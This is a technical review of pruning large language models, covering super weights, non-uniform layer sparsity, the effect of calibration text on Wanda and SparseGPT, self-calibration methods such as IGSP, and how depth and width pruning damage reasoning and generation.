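Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the enormous entry by 75%. Restoring the entry by hand without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Removing the weight also made common filler words more probable. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

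Magnitude pruning more likely collapses because it removes many modest weights attached to large inputs than because it removes super weights. Super weights are among the larger weights in their models, so a magnitude mask at 50% sparsity would almost certainly keep them.

The latest follow-up, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), repeated the deletions in five of the original models, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the two largest down-projection weights made no measurable difference. The paper concludes that not every language model shows the effect.

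That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the second group of weights by size rather than by looking for spikes. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, had already used spikes to find four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, and without them the model produced repetitive, uninformative text. The newer result does show that size alone cannot identify a super weight.

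Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B. Accuracy on a four-option test fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this control only once. The weights a model most needs may therefore be bad ones to train while leaving the rest fixed.

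Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Su, Li and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts cut its average on five reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing random experts had almost no effect. The model's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18 after the ten were removed, so perplexity alone would have badly understated the damage.

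Not all language models depend on a few individual weights. Andrew Wesel zeroed candidate super weights in several mixture-of-experts models for a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (2025). Only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text.

Several studies trace the large values to early layers. In Llama 2 7B, Yu, Wang and colleagues located the super weight in the second layer, where it carries the output of neuron 7890. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) identifies the same neuron by its exceptionally large incoming weights. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the extreme values to one or two early layers, usually their MLPs, and finds that layers near the end cancel them. The values appear on only a few tokens and barely change from one text to another, so they work much like fixed parameters. Changing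 how a model normalises its signals can suppress them without making the model worse at predicting text. Super weights therefore result from current designs and are not necessary for a capable language model.

### Dividing sparsity among layers

Wanda and SparseGPT normally remove the same share of weights from every matrix, but the share can also vary between layers. For example, a model with layers of equal size can reach 60% sparsity by losing 45% of the weights in half of its layers and 75% in the other half. Ranking all the model's weights together is not a reliable way to choose how much to remove from each layer, because each score measures error in one matrix's output, and equal errors in different matrices can have very different effects on the final prediction.

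Layers differ in how much pruning they tolerate. Frantar and Alistarh applied the 2:4 pattern to two thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, leaving the first, middle or last third dense. Both models did best with the last third dense, so the later layers were more sensitive to pruning. This is compatible with super weights being mostly in early layers, because a mask chosen using the layer's inputs will keep those few weights.

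A method called OWL removes fewer weights from layers that contain more outliers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates each layer's contribution with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what a member adds to every possible group of the others. The two approaches gave similar results on LLaMA-7B:

| Criterion and sparsity | Perplexity with OWL | Perplexity with Shapley values |
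|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, 30% | 6.74 | 6.68 |
| Wanda, 30% | 6.01 | 5.99 |
| SparseGPT, 30% | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Magnitude, 40% | 8.82 | 8.50 |

How sparsity is divided matters most for the weakest criterion and hardly at all for SparseGPT, at least at these low sparsities. Both columns use uneven sparsity, so the table does not show how much either approach gains over dividing it evenly.

Other methods learn how much to remove from each part of the network. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) trains a removal threshold for each group of similar neurons while holding total sparsity fixed. At 50% sparsity in LLaMA-2-7B, it kept 34.9% of the neurons in the groups whose importance varied most between texts, compared with 43.7% for FLAP, and kept more neurons in steadier groups instead. The amount removed from each part needs limits to avoid the kind of collapse that Barker and colleagues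 saw.

### What layer-by-layer scores miss

SparseGPT uses no information about the model's final output. In its layer-wise objective, errors of the same size in a matrix's output count equally, whether later layers amplify or shrink them. Suppose removing one weight changes an output by 0.2, which the next layer multiplies by 0.1, and removing another changes a different output by 0.1, which the next layer multiplies by 3. Pruning by a layer-wise score removes the second weight, although this changes the next layer's output by 0.3 and removing the first would change it by only 0.02. This helps explain why Roux and colleagues could reduce the error within layers and still get a worse model.

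Gradients offer a way around the problem. Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *NIRVANA*, score a weight by its estimated effect on the final output f:

```
|∂f/∂w · w|
```

Some gradient-based methods add up the weight scores over each neuron or attention head, rank these units across the whole model, and use a separate ratio to balance cuts between attention and MLPs. These scores can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of a small change to a weight, while pruning sets the weight to zero. Methods that train the mask against the final output, or remove weights in stages, avoid some of this error but need more computation.

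Scoring each matrix alone also ignores how matrices interact. In an attention head, for example, the importance of a query weight depends on the key weights, and vice versa. *QK-Wanda* (2026) scores the query and key matrices together. With 80% of the query and key weights in Llama-2-7B removed, joint scoring gave a perplexity of 8.31 and an average accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 12.54 and 52.6% for ordinary Wanda. In a newer set of models, those pruned with joint scoring were less accurate than those pruned with Wanda at 1 and 3 billion parameters, but about one percentage point more accurate at 8 billion.

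Any score that uses inputs depends on the text they come from. Liu and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by importance twice, using a different sample of text each time. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 when both samples came from the same collection, but 0.62 when one came from Wikipedia and the other from the Penn Treebank, which is mostly news text. Some neurons kept nearly the same rank, while others moved a long way.

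## How calibration text decides which weights survive

Wanda and SparseGPT score weights using sample text, called calibration data, so the same method applied to the same model extracts different subnetworks if the text differs. A typical calibration set has 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens in total. Most studies draw the passages at random from C4, and for some years researchers assumed that the choice of text hardly mattered.

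Even different random samples from C4 can produce noticeably different models. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) pruned LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT ten times, using a new sample from C4 each time. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. These differences don't always show up in perplexity. When they pruned Vicuna-7B using ten samples of news articles, perplexity stayed close to 12.7 but accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

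### How the text reaches the weights

Wanda uses the text only to measure the size of each input. Suppose two weights of 0.5 feed the same neuron, and the input to weight A is close to zero in web text but large in code:

```
                                  weight A    weight B
input norm, web text              0.1         1.0
input norm, code                  4.0         1.0
Wanda score, web text             0.05        0.5
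Wanda score, code                 2.0         0.5
Wanda score, one quarter code     1.0         0.5
```

If only one weight can stay, calibrating on web text keeps B and calibrating on code keeps A. A mixture with one quarter code also keeps A, because the norm squares values before adding them, so a few large values outweigh many small ones. A modest share of specialised text can therefore preserve the weights that a specialised ability needs, if their inputs are large on that text.

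SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust the weights it keeps, and that adjustment can increase the error on other text. In the earlier example with two correlated inputs, deleting a weight of 0.5 caused an error of 0.25, and raising the other weight from 1 to 1.4 cut it to 0.09. The error after this adjustment is 0.41 − 0.4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs, which was 0.8 on the calibration text. On text where the inputs are uncorrelated, the error is 0.41, compared with 0.25 without the adjustment.

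SparseGPT needs more calibration text than Wanda. With a single passage from C4, Williams and Aletras got a perplexity of 55.3 for LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT and 12.5 with Wanda. With 128 passages, SparseGPT's perplexity fell to 11.1 and Wanda's to 11.6. SparseGPT has to estimate how every pair of a layer's inputs varies together, and one passage of 2,048 tokens is too little text to do that for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

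### Four abilities under one budget

In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu and colleagues measured which abilities each kind of calibration text preserves. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using 15 public datasets, including web pages, encyclopedia articles, instructions, everyday reasoning questions, code and maths problems. Each calibration set had 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and they averaged results over eight random seeds.

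The table gives retention in percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B, pruned by SparseGPT to 60% sparsity. The tests cover the same four abilities as the earlier comparison of pruning criteria. The code tests involve writing short programs, and the maths tests range from school problems to harder ones. GSM8K and MetaMath are collections of maths problems with worked solutions. The even mixture takes a quarter of its sequences from text suited to each ability.

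| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Even mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The C4 row is the SparseGPT result from that comparison, with almost no coding ability left. Calibrating on MetaMath preserved over half of the maths ability but reduced general ability somewhat. The even mixture lost only one point of general ability compared with C4 and recovered half of the code ability, so a subnetwork of this size can support both general and code ability, but calibrating on C4 fails to find it.

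The results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Calibrating with C4 preserved 75.8% of general ability and 6.3% of code ability, while the mixture preserved 73.0% and 62.9%. Pruning damaged the 70-billion-parameter model less, but code retention still depended on the calibration text, rising from 30.2% with C4 to 68.5% with the mixture.

Each part of the mixture helps preserve a different ability. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, leaving out the programs cut code retention from 52.3% to 19.9%, and leaving out the maths problems cut maths retention from 37.8% to 18.6%. The exact proportions matter less. Small shifts away from equal shares lowered average retention by at most 1.5 points, though tripling the weight of one group lowered it by three to five points.

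Less is known about which properties of a text make it useful. Xu and colleagues checked 48 correlations between properties of the 15 collections and retention. The only one that survived correction for multiple testing was that repetitive text preserved less general ability under Wanda. A weaker pattern was that text the model could predict more easily tended to preserve maths and code, while less predictable text tended to preserve general ability. This might explain why maths problems protected code better than web pages did, but 15 collections are too few to confirm it.

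Some of the mixture's text comes from the training portions of collections that also supply test questions, so it may mainly prepare the model for those tests. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on other tests, where average retention was 64.4% with the mixture and 44.4% with C4. On the new maths tests, retention was 74.2% and 55.2%. The new code tests are weaker evidence because they reuse problems from the original tests, with stricter checks.

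### Sparsity and the choice of method

The choice of text matters more as pruning removes more weights. This table shows how many points of average retention the even mixture gained over C4.

| Method and model | 30% sparsity | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| SparseGPT, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 5.1 | 12.1 | 23.9 |
| Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
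| Wanda, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 13.9 |

The 11.5 looks like an outlier, because C4 did unusually badly in that setting. The general pattern makes sense if some of a trained model's weights contribute little to any ability. Light pruning can remove mostly those weights. Heavier pruning also has to remove weights that some ability depends on, and the calibration text determines which ability gets worse.

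The choice of calibration text mattered much less under Wanda on LLaMA-3.1-8B. At 60% sparsity, average retention ranged only from 34.0% to 38.5% across the main calibration sets. Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT is more sensitive because the text also determines how it adjusts the remaining weights, but they note that the difference in spread does not prove this. Wanda's narrow range may partly reflect that it had already destroyed most of the code and maths ability at 60% sparsity, so better text could preserve little more. This cannot fully explain the gap between the methods, which was already large at 50% sparsity.

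The calibration text also changes how the two methods compare. At 50% sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT beat Wanda by 0.9 points when both used C4, and by 13.3 points when both used the even mixture. Comparisons that use only C4 can therefore make SparseGPT's weight adjustments look almost useless. At 60% sparsity, switching from Wanda to SparseGPT while keeping C4 gained 6.0 points, about a third of what SparseGPT gained from better text.

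### Why an earlier study found smaller differences

Williams and Aletras compared five sources of calibration text on nine models, with ten samples from each source. Under SparseGPT, the average accuracy for the best and worst sources differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Under Wanda, the difference was at most 0.8 points on the LLaMA and Vicuna models but reached 2.2 on one OPT model. They called the variation substantial because earlier work had treated pruning as robust to the choice of text. Xu and colleagues describe the same differences as modest.

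The two studies are compatible because they measured different abilities. Williams and Aletras used mainly commonsense tests, with none for code or maths, and all five of their calibration sources were broad collections of general text, news or encyclopedia articles. Xu and colleagues also found little variation in commonsense accuracy. Across four calibration sets, it differed by 2.85 points on average, or about 3.5 points when converted to retention, while code retention differed by 51.9 points.

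Sparsity does not explain the disagreement. The earlier study used the 2:4 pattern, which does more damage than unstructured 50% sparsity. When Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to this pattern using Wanda with C4 as calibration text, average retention was 33.8%, almost the same as at 60% unstructured sparsity, and code retention was 3.3%. The models in the earlier study may well have suffered similar losses in code, but its tests could not have detected them.

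An average that includes every ability can still hide differences between calibration sets, because gains in one ability can offset losses in another. When Wanda pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity, four of the single-source sets gave average retention within 0.9 points of one another but differed by about seven points on general ability, seven on code and six on maths.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, did test maths and code, and found effects between these extremes. They pruned an instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT. Replacing Wikipedia calibration text with maths questions raised maths accuracy from 19.2% to 23.6%, and replacing it with questions about code raised code accuracy from 15.3% to 19.3%. Each gain is about a quarter of the score with Wikipedia text. Both replacements lowered commonsense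 accuracy by two to three points and worsened perplexity.

### Removing layers and directions

Methods that remove larger parts of a model use the text differently. SliceGPT shrinks the vectors that pass between layers by dropping the directions in which they vary least on the calibration text. ShortGPT removes whole layers, starting with those whose output is most similar to their input. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, compared the two methods on a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers. Because Tulu 3 is public, they could calibrate on the same data.

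After SliceGPT pruned 20% of the model, the model was trained further to recover lost performance. The texts used for calibration and for recovery training were varied separately, using C4 and two instruction datasets, Tulu 3 and Alpaca. The scores are in percent.

| Calibration text | Recovery text | Classification | Following instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Alpaca | 67.2 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
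| C4 | Tulu 3 | 66.3 | 51.2 | 19.9 |
| Tulu 3 | Alpaca | 67.9 | 49.5 | 69.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 69.6 |

The calibration text affected coding performance far more than the recovery text did. Further training on Tulu 3 could not undo most of the damage from calibrating on C4. Instruction following depended on both texts, while classification scores barely changed.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a model's own training corpus is consistently the best choice for both steps. Their results support this for the harder tasks, but for classification, using Tulu 3 in both steps did slightly worse than two of the other combinations. It is also unclear how much matching the model's training data matters in itself. Tulu 3 contains many programming examples, so its advantage, like the even mixture's, may come partly from covering code.

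SliceGPT also benefited from a larger calibration set. Its average classification accuracy before recovery rose from 54.8% with 128 examples to 60.3% with 1,024, and then levelled off.

ShortGPT was much more stable. Ding and colleagues ranked the layers using five texts, and layers 23 to 28 were always the six least important. The same six ranked lowest in a second model, which they had made by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step. Removing 20% of the model means removing about six layers, so ShortGPT would extract the same subnetwork with any of these texts.

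Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found that the text does affect ShortGPT in some other models. They ranked layers using old books and two sets of competition maths problems. For Qwen3-8B, the first three layers to be removed were 20, 17 and 21 with the books, but 2, 3 and 1 with one of the maths sets. In s1.1-7B, a model trained for long reasoning, layer 2 came first with that maths set but was not among the first ten with the books. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first three always came from layers 23 to 27.

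Wang and colleagues suggest that calibration text matters more for specialised models. But both models that changed are Qwen models, since s1.1-7B is fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reasoning model that Ding and colleagues built on Llama was stable, even when they calibrated with its own reasoning data. The difference may therefore come from the model family rather than reasoning training. Comparing a Qwen model's layer rankings before and after reasoning training would be a better test.

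How much the calibration text matters also depends on how a method handles layers. LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers instead of deleting them, chose layer 34 of Qwen3-8B first whether the calibration text was Wikipedia or maths. Its choices for s1.1-7B changed only modestly with the text.

### Text written by the model

Using a model's own training data for calibration is often impossible because many developers do not release it. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2025) proposed having the model write its own calibration text, since its output should roughly resemble its training data. The paper found that this text was consistently competitive with real data and often better. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (Ji, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, SGS, that also filters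 the generated text before using it.

Self-generated calibration text can have a very small advantage over web text at moderate sparsity. In tests by He and colleagues that pruned LLaMA3-8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, self-generated text raised commonsense accuracy by 0.9 points over C4, and maths and code accuracy by 0.2 points or less.

The gains were larger at 60% sparsity. When Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, average retention was 46.7% with self-calibration, 44.3% with SGS and 40.0% with C4. Code retention rose from 0.4% with C4 to 26.4% with self-calibration. Self-calibration and SGS still fell well short of the even mixture's average of 58.8%, because they generate one general pool of text without ensuring that it covers each ability.

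Xu and colleagues therefore developed a method called IGSP, which asks the model for each kind of text separately:

1. Prompt the model to write a pool of text for each of the four abilities, such as school maths problems or Python functions.
2. Discard passages whose perplexity falls outside a fixed range for that ability. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the range is 2 to 4 for maths and 5 to 12 for general text.
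3. From what remains, choose 32 passages per ability, preferring those that add new four-word sequences.

IGSP scored 57.1% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, close to the even mixture of real text. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 75.8%, slightly above the mixture's 74.0%. Removing the division into abilities lowered the LLaMA-3.1-8B score the most, by 12.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the perplexity ranges and 5.6 for the preference for new word sequences. With the division alone, using random passages from the four pools, the score was 49.2%, only 2.5 points above ordinary self-calibration.

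Both IGSP and the even mixture require someone to list in advance the abilities worth protecting. Xu and colleagues used the same four categories to build the calibration sets and to score the models, and all their tests were in English. Pruning could remove an ability missing from such a list without lowering any of the scores. This could happen to other languages, for example, since He and colleagues found that compressed models did better in a given language when calibrated on text in that language than on English text.

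## Removing weights, channels or whole layers

Removing single weights preserves the most ability at a given size, but it often doesn't make the model faster. Engineers who need speed remove larger units, either channels and attention heads, which makes the model narrower, or whole layers, which makes it shallower. Removing larger units lowers accuracy more. Among the half-sized models in *Small LLMs*, those made by removing channels did worse than those made by removing single weights, and those made by removing layers did worse still.

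### Why single-weight sparsity brings little speed

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the graphics processor reads nearly every weight from memory but does very little arithmetic with each one. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so skipping multiplications saves almost no time unless the weights also take up less memory. Kim, Lee and Do (2026) explain in *Unified Static–Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* that general-purpose sparse software therefore often fails to speed up models at 30% to 60% sparsity, the usual range for language models.

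Much of the trouble comes from recording which weights remain. With 16-bit weights at 50% sparsity, the processor has to read this many bits for each weight in the original matrix:

```
dense matrix                                           16
kept weights, each with a 32-bit position    0.5 × (16 + 32)  =  24
kept weights, each with a 16-bit position    0.5 × (16 + 16)  =  16
kept weights, plus a one-bit mask entry      0.5 × 16 + 1     =   9
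```

The 32-bit format has the same overhead that Barker's group calculated for OPT-2.7B. The one-bit mask could make reading the weights up to 1.8 times faster, but only 1.3 times at 30% sparsity. The processor also has to unpack them. The 2:4 pattern also needs 9 bits, but it is regular enough for a chip to have circuits built for it.

Newer software lets unstructured pruning speed up models at sparsities below 90%, the threshold that Ding and colleagues cite as a rule of thumb for Nvidia processors. Language models can tolerate only much lower sparsity than that. SpInfer loads the weights in compressed form and rebuilds small dense blocks just before multiplying. Kim and colleagues combined a compact mask format with skipping the weights attached to unimportant inputs for the current token. Their system was on average 1.24 to 1.37 times as fast as earlier sparse systems such as SpInfer.

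Removing layers needs no special software. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed about a quarter of the layers from a Llama and a Qwen model. Both models used 20% to 25% less memory and ran about 1.3 times as fast, close to the 1.33 times expected if every layer took equal time.

### Scoring layers

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from a 32-layer model, so most methods score each layer and remove the lowest. *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a widely used score called Block Influence:

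```
BI_i  =  1 − average of cos(x_i, x_(i+1))
```

Here x_i is a token's vector as it enters layer i, and x_(i+1) is the vector as it leaves. The average is over all the tokens in the calibration text. If a token's vector is (3, 4), a layer that adds (0.4, −0.3) produces (3.4, 3.7), which points in nearly the same direction, so the score is 0.005. A layer that adds (−4, 3) produces (−1, 7) and scores 0.29. Real layers are often closer to the first case. In the models tested in *FoldGPT* (2024), most middle layers had a cosine above 0.9, which means a score below 0.1.

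The score makes sense because removing a layer that barely changes the residual stream leaves later layers with almost the same input. But the score measures only how much a layer changes the vector's direction, and a small change can still be essential. It also ignores length, so a layer that doubled every vector would score zero.

Other methods measure the effect of removal more directly. One removes each layer in turn and records the model's perplexity, and another uses gradients to estimate the effect on the loss. SLEB removes one layer, rescores the rest and repeats, because removing one layer can make another more important. Ding and colleagues compared these methods on the Tulu version of Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20% of the model and then training it further on Tulu 3.

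| Layer score | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 74.2 | 62.4 |
| Gradient estimate (Shortened-Taylor) | 69.0 | 56.1 |
| SLEB | 66.7 | 49.1 |
| Block Influence (ShortGPT) | 66.4 | 49.4 |
| Perplexity without the layer (Shortened-PPL) | 64.5 | 37.8 |

In the classification tests the model chooses among given answers, while in most of the generation tests it has to follow instructions, recall facts or write short programs. Choosing layers by perplexity gave the worst results on both, even though perplexity is measured by actually removing the layer. The gap between the best and worst layer scores was four times as large on generation as on classification, so a comparison based on classification alone would make the choice of score look fairly unimportant.

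### Deep layers and attention layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that many layers are unnecessary. For each block of n consecutive layers, the researchers measured the angle between the vector entering the block and the vector leaving it. They removed the block with the smallest angle, then trained the model briefly to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, stayed almost flat as they removed more layers, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. This happened when they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models.

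The layers that changed the stream least were mostly deep ones. Removing the deepest layers, except the last, worked nearly as well as choosing layers by angle. Gromov and colleagues suggested that either pretraining makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers store most of the knowledge. They also reported that pruning steadily worsened the prediction of web text, and that removing any layers harmed performance on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage.

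Removing consecutive layers had looked like a bad idea a few years earlier. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) trained a language model while randomly skipping layers, then pruned it. Keeping every other layer was hard to beat, and removing consecutive layers was harmful. The earlier and later models are too different to compare directly, but training clearly affects which layers a model can lose. According to *Don't Drop Dropout*, models trained with random skipping better tolerate having layers removed later, although developers of large language models have mostly stopped using random skipping.

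Pruning can also remove only a layer's attention part or only its MLP part. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored the two parts separately, using the cosine between input and output, and removed the lowest-scoring ones without further training. The table shows their results for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers. The weight counts follow from the model's dimensions.

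| Removed | Weights removed | Average accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.2 | 1.00 times |
| 8 attention parts | 0.8 billion | 68.1 | 1.13 times |
| 20 attention parts | 2.1 billion | 64.9 | 1.40 times |
| 8 MLP parts | 1.7 billion | 61.9 | 1.08 times |
| 8 whole layers | 2.5 billion | 60.7 | 1.24 times |

Each MLP part in this model holds twice as many weights as an attention part, so removing eight of each is not an equal comparison. But removing 20 attention parts deletes more weights than removing 8 MLPs, and it still did less harm. It also sped the model up much more, partly because an attention part has to look up stored information about every earlier token.

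Larger models lost less accuracy when attention parts were removed. With half of these parts gone, Llama-3-8B fell from 67.6% to 55.4%, while Llama-3-70B fell from 75.1% to 73.3%. A later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), attributes the small contribution of many attention parts to three causes: their heads attend to few tokens, the vectors of different tokens have already become similar, and their outputs are small relative to the stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one form of this redundancy, in which many heads in deeper layers attend mainly to the marker that opens every text. Removing those heads left accuracy close to the original.

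All the tests in the 2024 study, however, gave the model a fixed set of answers to choose from.

### Depth against width

Ding and colleagues compared depth pruning with width pruning on the Tulu instruction model and their step-by-step reasoning model. They calibrated and retrained each model on its own training data. The table compares the best of the four depth methods in each setting with SliceGPT, a width method.

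| Tests | Share removed | Best depth method | SliceGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (dense 74.2) | 20% | 69.0 | 66.7 |
| | 40% | 59.0 | 52.9 |
| | 60% | 45.2 | 42.6 |
| Generation (dense 62.4) | 20% | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| | 40% | 38.4 | 45.6 |
| | 60% | 16.0 | 28.8 |
| Reasoning (dense 35.7) | 20% | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| | 40% | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| | 60% | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Depth pruning was better for classification at every pruning level, though guessing would average about 36% on those tests. For generation and reasoning, it was better at 20% pruning but worse at 40%. At 60%, models pruned by either method had almost no reasoning ability left.

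The reasoning averages understate how much depth matters for mathematics. They include GPQA, a set of four-option science questions on which guessing scores 25%. At 40% removal, GPQA accounted for over two thirds of the best depth method's average. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the dense reasoning model scored 71.8%. At 20% removal, SliceGPT scored 60.0% and the best depth method scored 53.4%. At 40% removal, the scores were 29.0% and 4.4%. Depth pruning still had a slightly higher average at 20% removal, mostly because of a set of engineering entrance exam questions.

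Ding and colleagues conclude that preserving depth matters more than preserving width at high sparsity, but they generalise too far from one good width-pruning method. Their other width method, LLM-Pruner, removes groups of connected heads and neurons. At 40% removal it scored 27.0 on generation and 4.7 on reasoning, below the best depth method on both. How a method narrows the model seems to matter as much as whether it prunes width or depth.

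They also found that every depth method lost over 42% of the reasoning model's score at 20% removal, while the best one lost only 7% of the instruction model's classification score. The two models took different tests, which may account for the gap, so this does not show that reasoning models are more fragile.

A third approach, dynamic pruning, skips different parts of the model for different tokens. The full model stays in memory, so this saves computation but not storage. With 60% of the model skipped on average, SkipGPT scored 71.8 on classification and 59.7 on generation, close to the dense instruction model. No fixed subnetwork in the study came close, which suggests that most tokens need only part of the network, but different tokens need different parts. On the reasoning model, SkipGPT scored 2.7 with 20% skipped, and the output was repetitive and incoherent. Ding and colleagues suspect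 that switching parts so freely disrupts long computations. A more constrained method, MOD, scored 14.3, still below the fixed methods.

### Long reasoning and the case against deep layers

Removing only one or two layers can damage a model. In an October 2025 study, Wang and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove layers from Qwen3-8B, which can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but accuracy on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, was close to zero once 10% of the layers had been removed.

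Reasoning models normally do better when they can think for longer, and Wang and colleagues tested whether this remains true after layers are removed. They removed layers by three methods and averaged the results. With one layer gone, Qwen3-8B solved 35.2% of the AIME24 problems when limited to 512 tokens of reasoning and 44.8% when allowed 8,192. With two layers gone, it solved 7.8% and 14.8%. Longer reasoning still helped slightly, but not enough to make up for losing the second layer. Sampling up to 32 answers to each problem did not close the gap with the full model either. A second model, s1.1-7B, lost much of the benefit of longer reasoning after just one layer was removed.

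Many of the failures were loops. In one case, s1.1-7B with a layer missing correctly found that a problem depended on the prime number 17, then repeatedly stated that 17 divides 83,521 − 17. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same 30-token passage at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% after ShortGPT removed one layer, and to 100% after it removed two.

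Looping is probably more a symptom of the lost reasoning ability than its cause. If repetition were the main problem, penalising repeated tokens should have helped, but when one layer was removed from Qwen3-8B, a strong penalty cut the pruned model's accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%. Further training removed nearly all the verbatim loops but did not restore the lost reasoning ability.

These results narrow the conclusion that many people drew from Gromov and colleagues. Deep layers may be unnecessary for choosing an answer to an exam question, but when Wang and colleagues removed the layers of their two models one at a time, they found that almost all of them mattered for long reasoning.

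The layers that matter for reasoning can lie near the middle of a model, although Gromov and colleagues had proposed that they always lie deep. Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers and tested school mathematics, programming and summarisation. In Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic suffered most when they removed layers near the middle, and removing some deeper layers had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, some early layers were dispensable and deeper ones mattered for arithmetic. Removing layer 23 sharply increased mismatched brackets in the programs Qwen wrote. Summaries stayed about as good in most cases.

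Some independent evidence suggests that models use their later layers poorly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervened on individual layers and found that the second half of a model does not build further on the intermediate results of the first, and that harder inputs did not lead to deeper processing. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar under-use across Qwen2.5 models that differ in size and training. But a model may still need layers that it uses inefficiently. If each late layer makes a small, separate correction to the next-token prediction, a long answer may depend on all of those corrections.

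### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same pruned models on several kinds of task. They removed either eight attention parts or eight MLP parts from Mistral-7B, without further training. For the retrieval tests, in which the model has to find relevant documents, they used a version of Mistral adapted for search.

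| Tests | Dense | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLP parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Retrieval, average | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Generation, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (one of the generation tests) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Removing the attention parts did not lower the multiple-choice score, but the generation average fell by about 40%. Without the MLP parts, the model kept most of its multiple-choice score but could generate almost nothing useful. Some of the generation tests are weak evidence, since even the dense model solved only 4.9% of the problems in one programming test, but the fall on GSM8K is clear. On retrieval, removing attention did more harm than removing the MLP parts, which is the reverse of the usual ranking.

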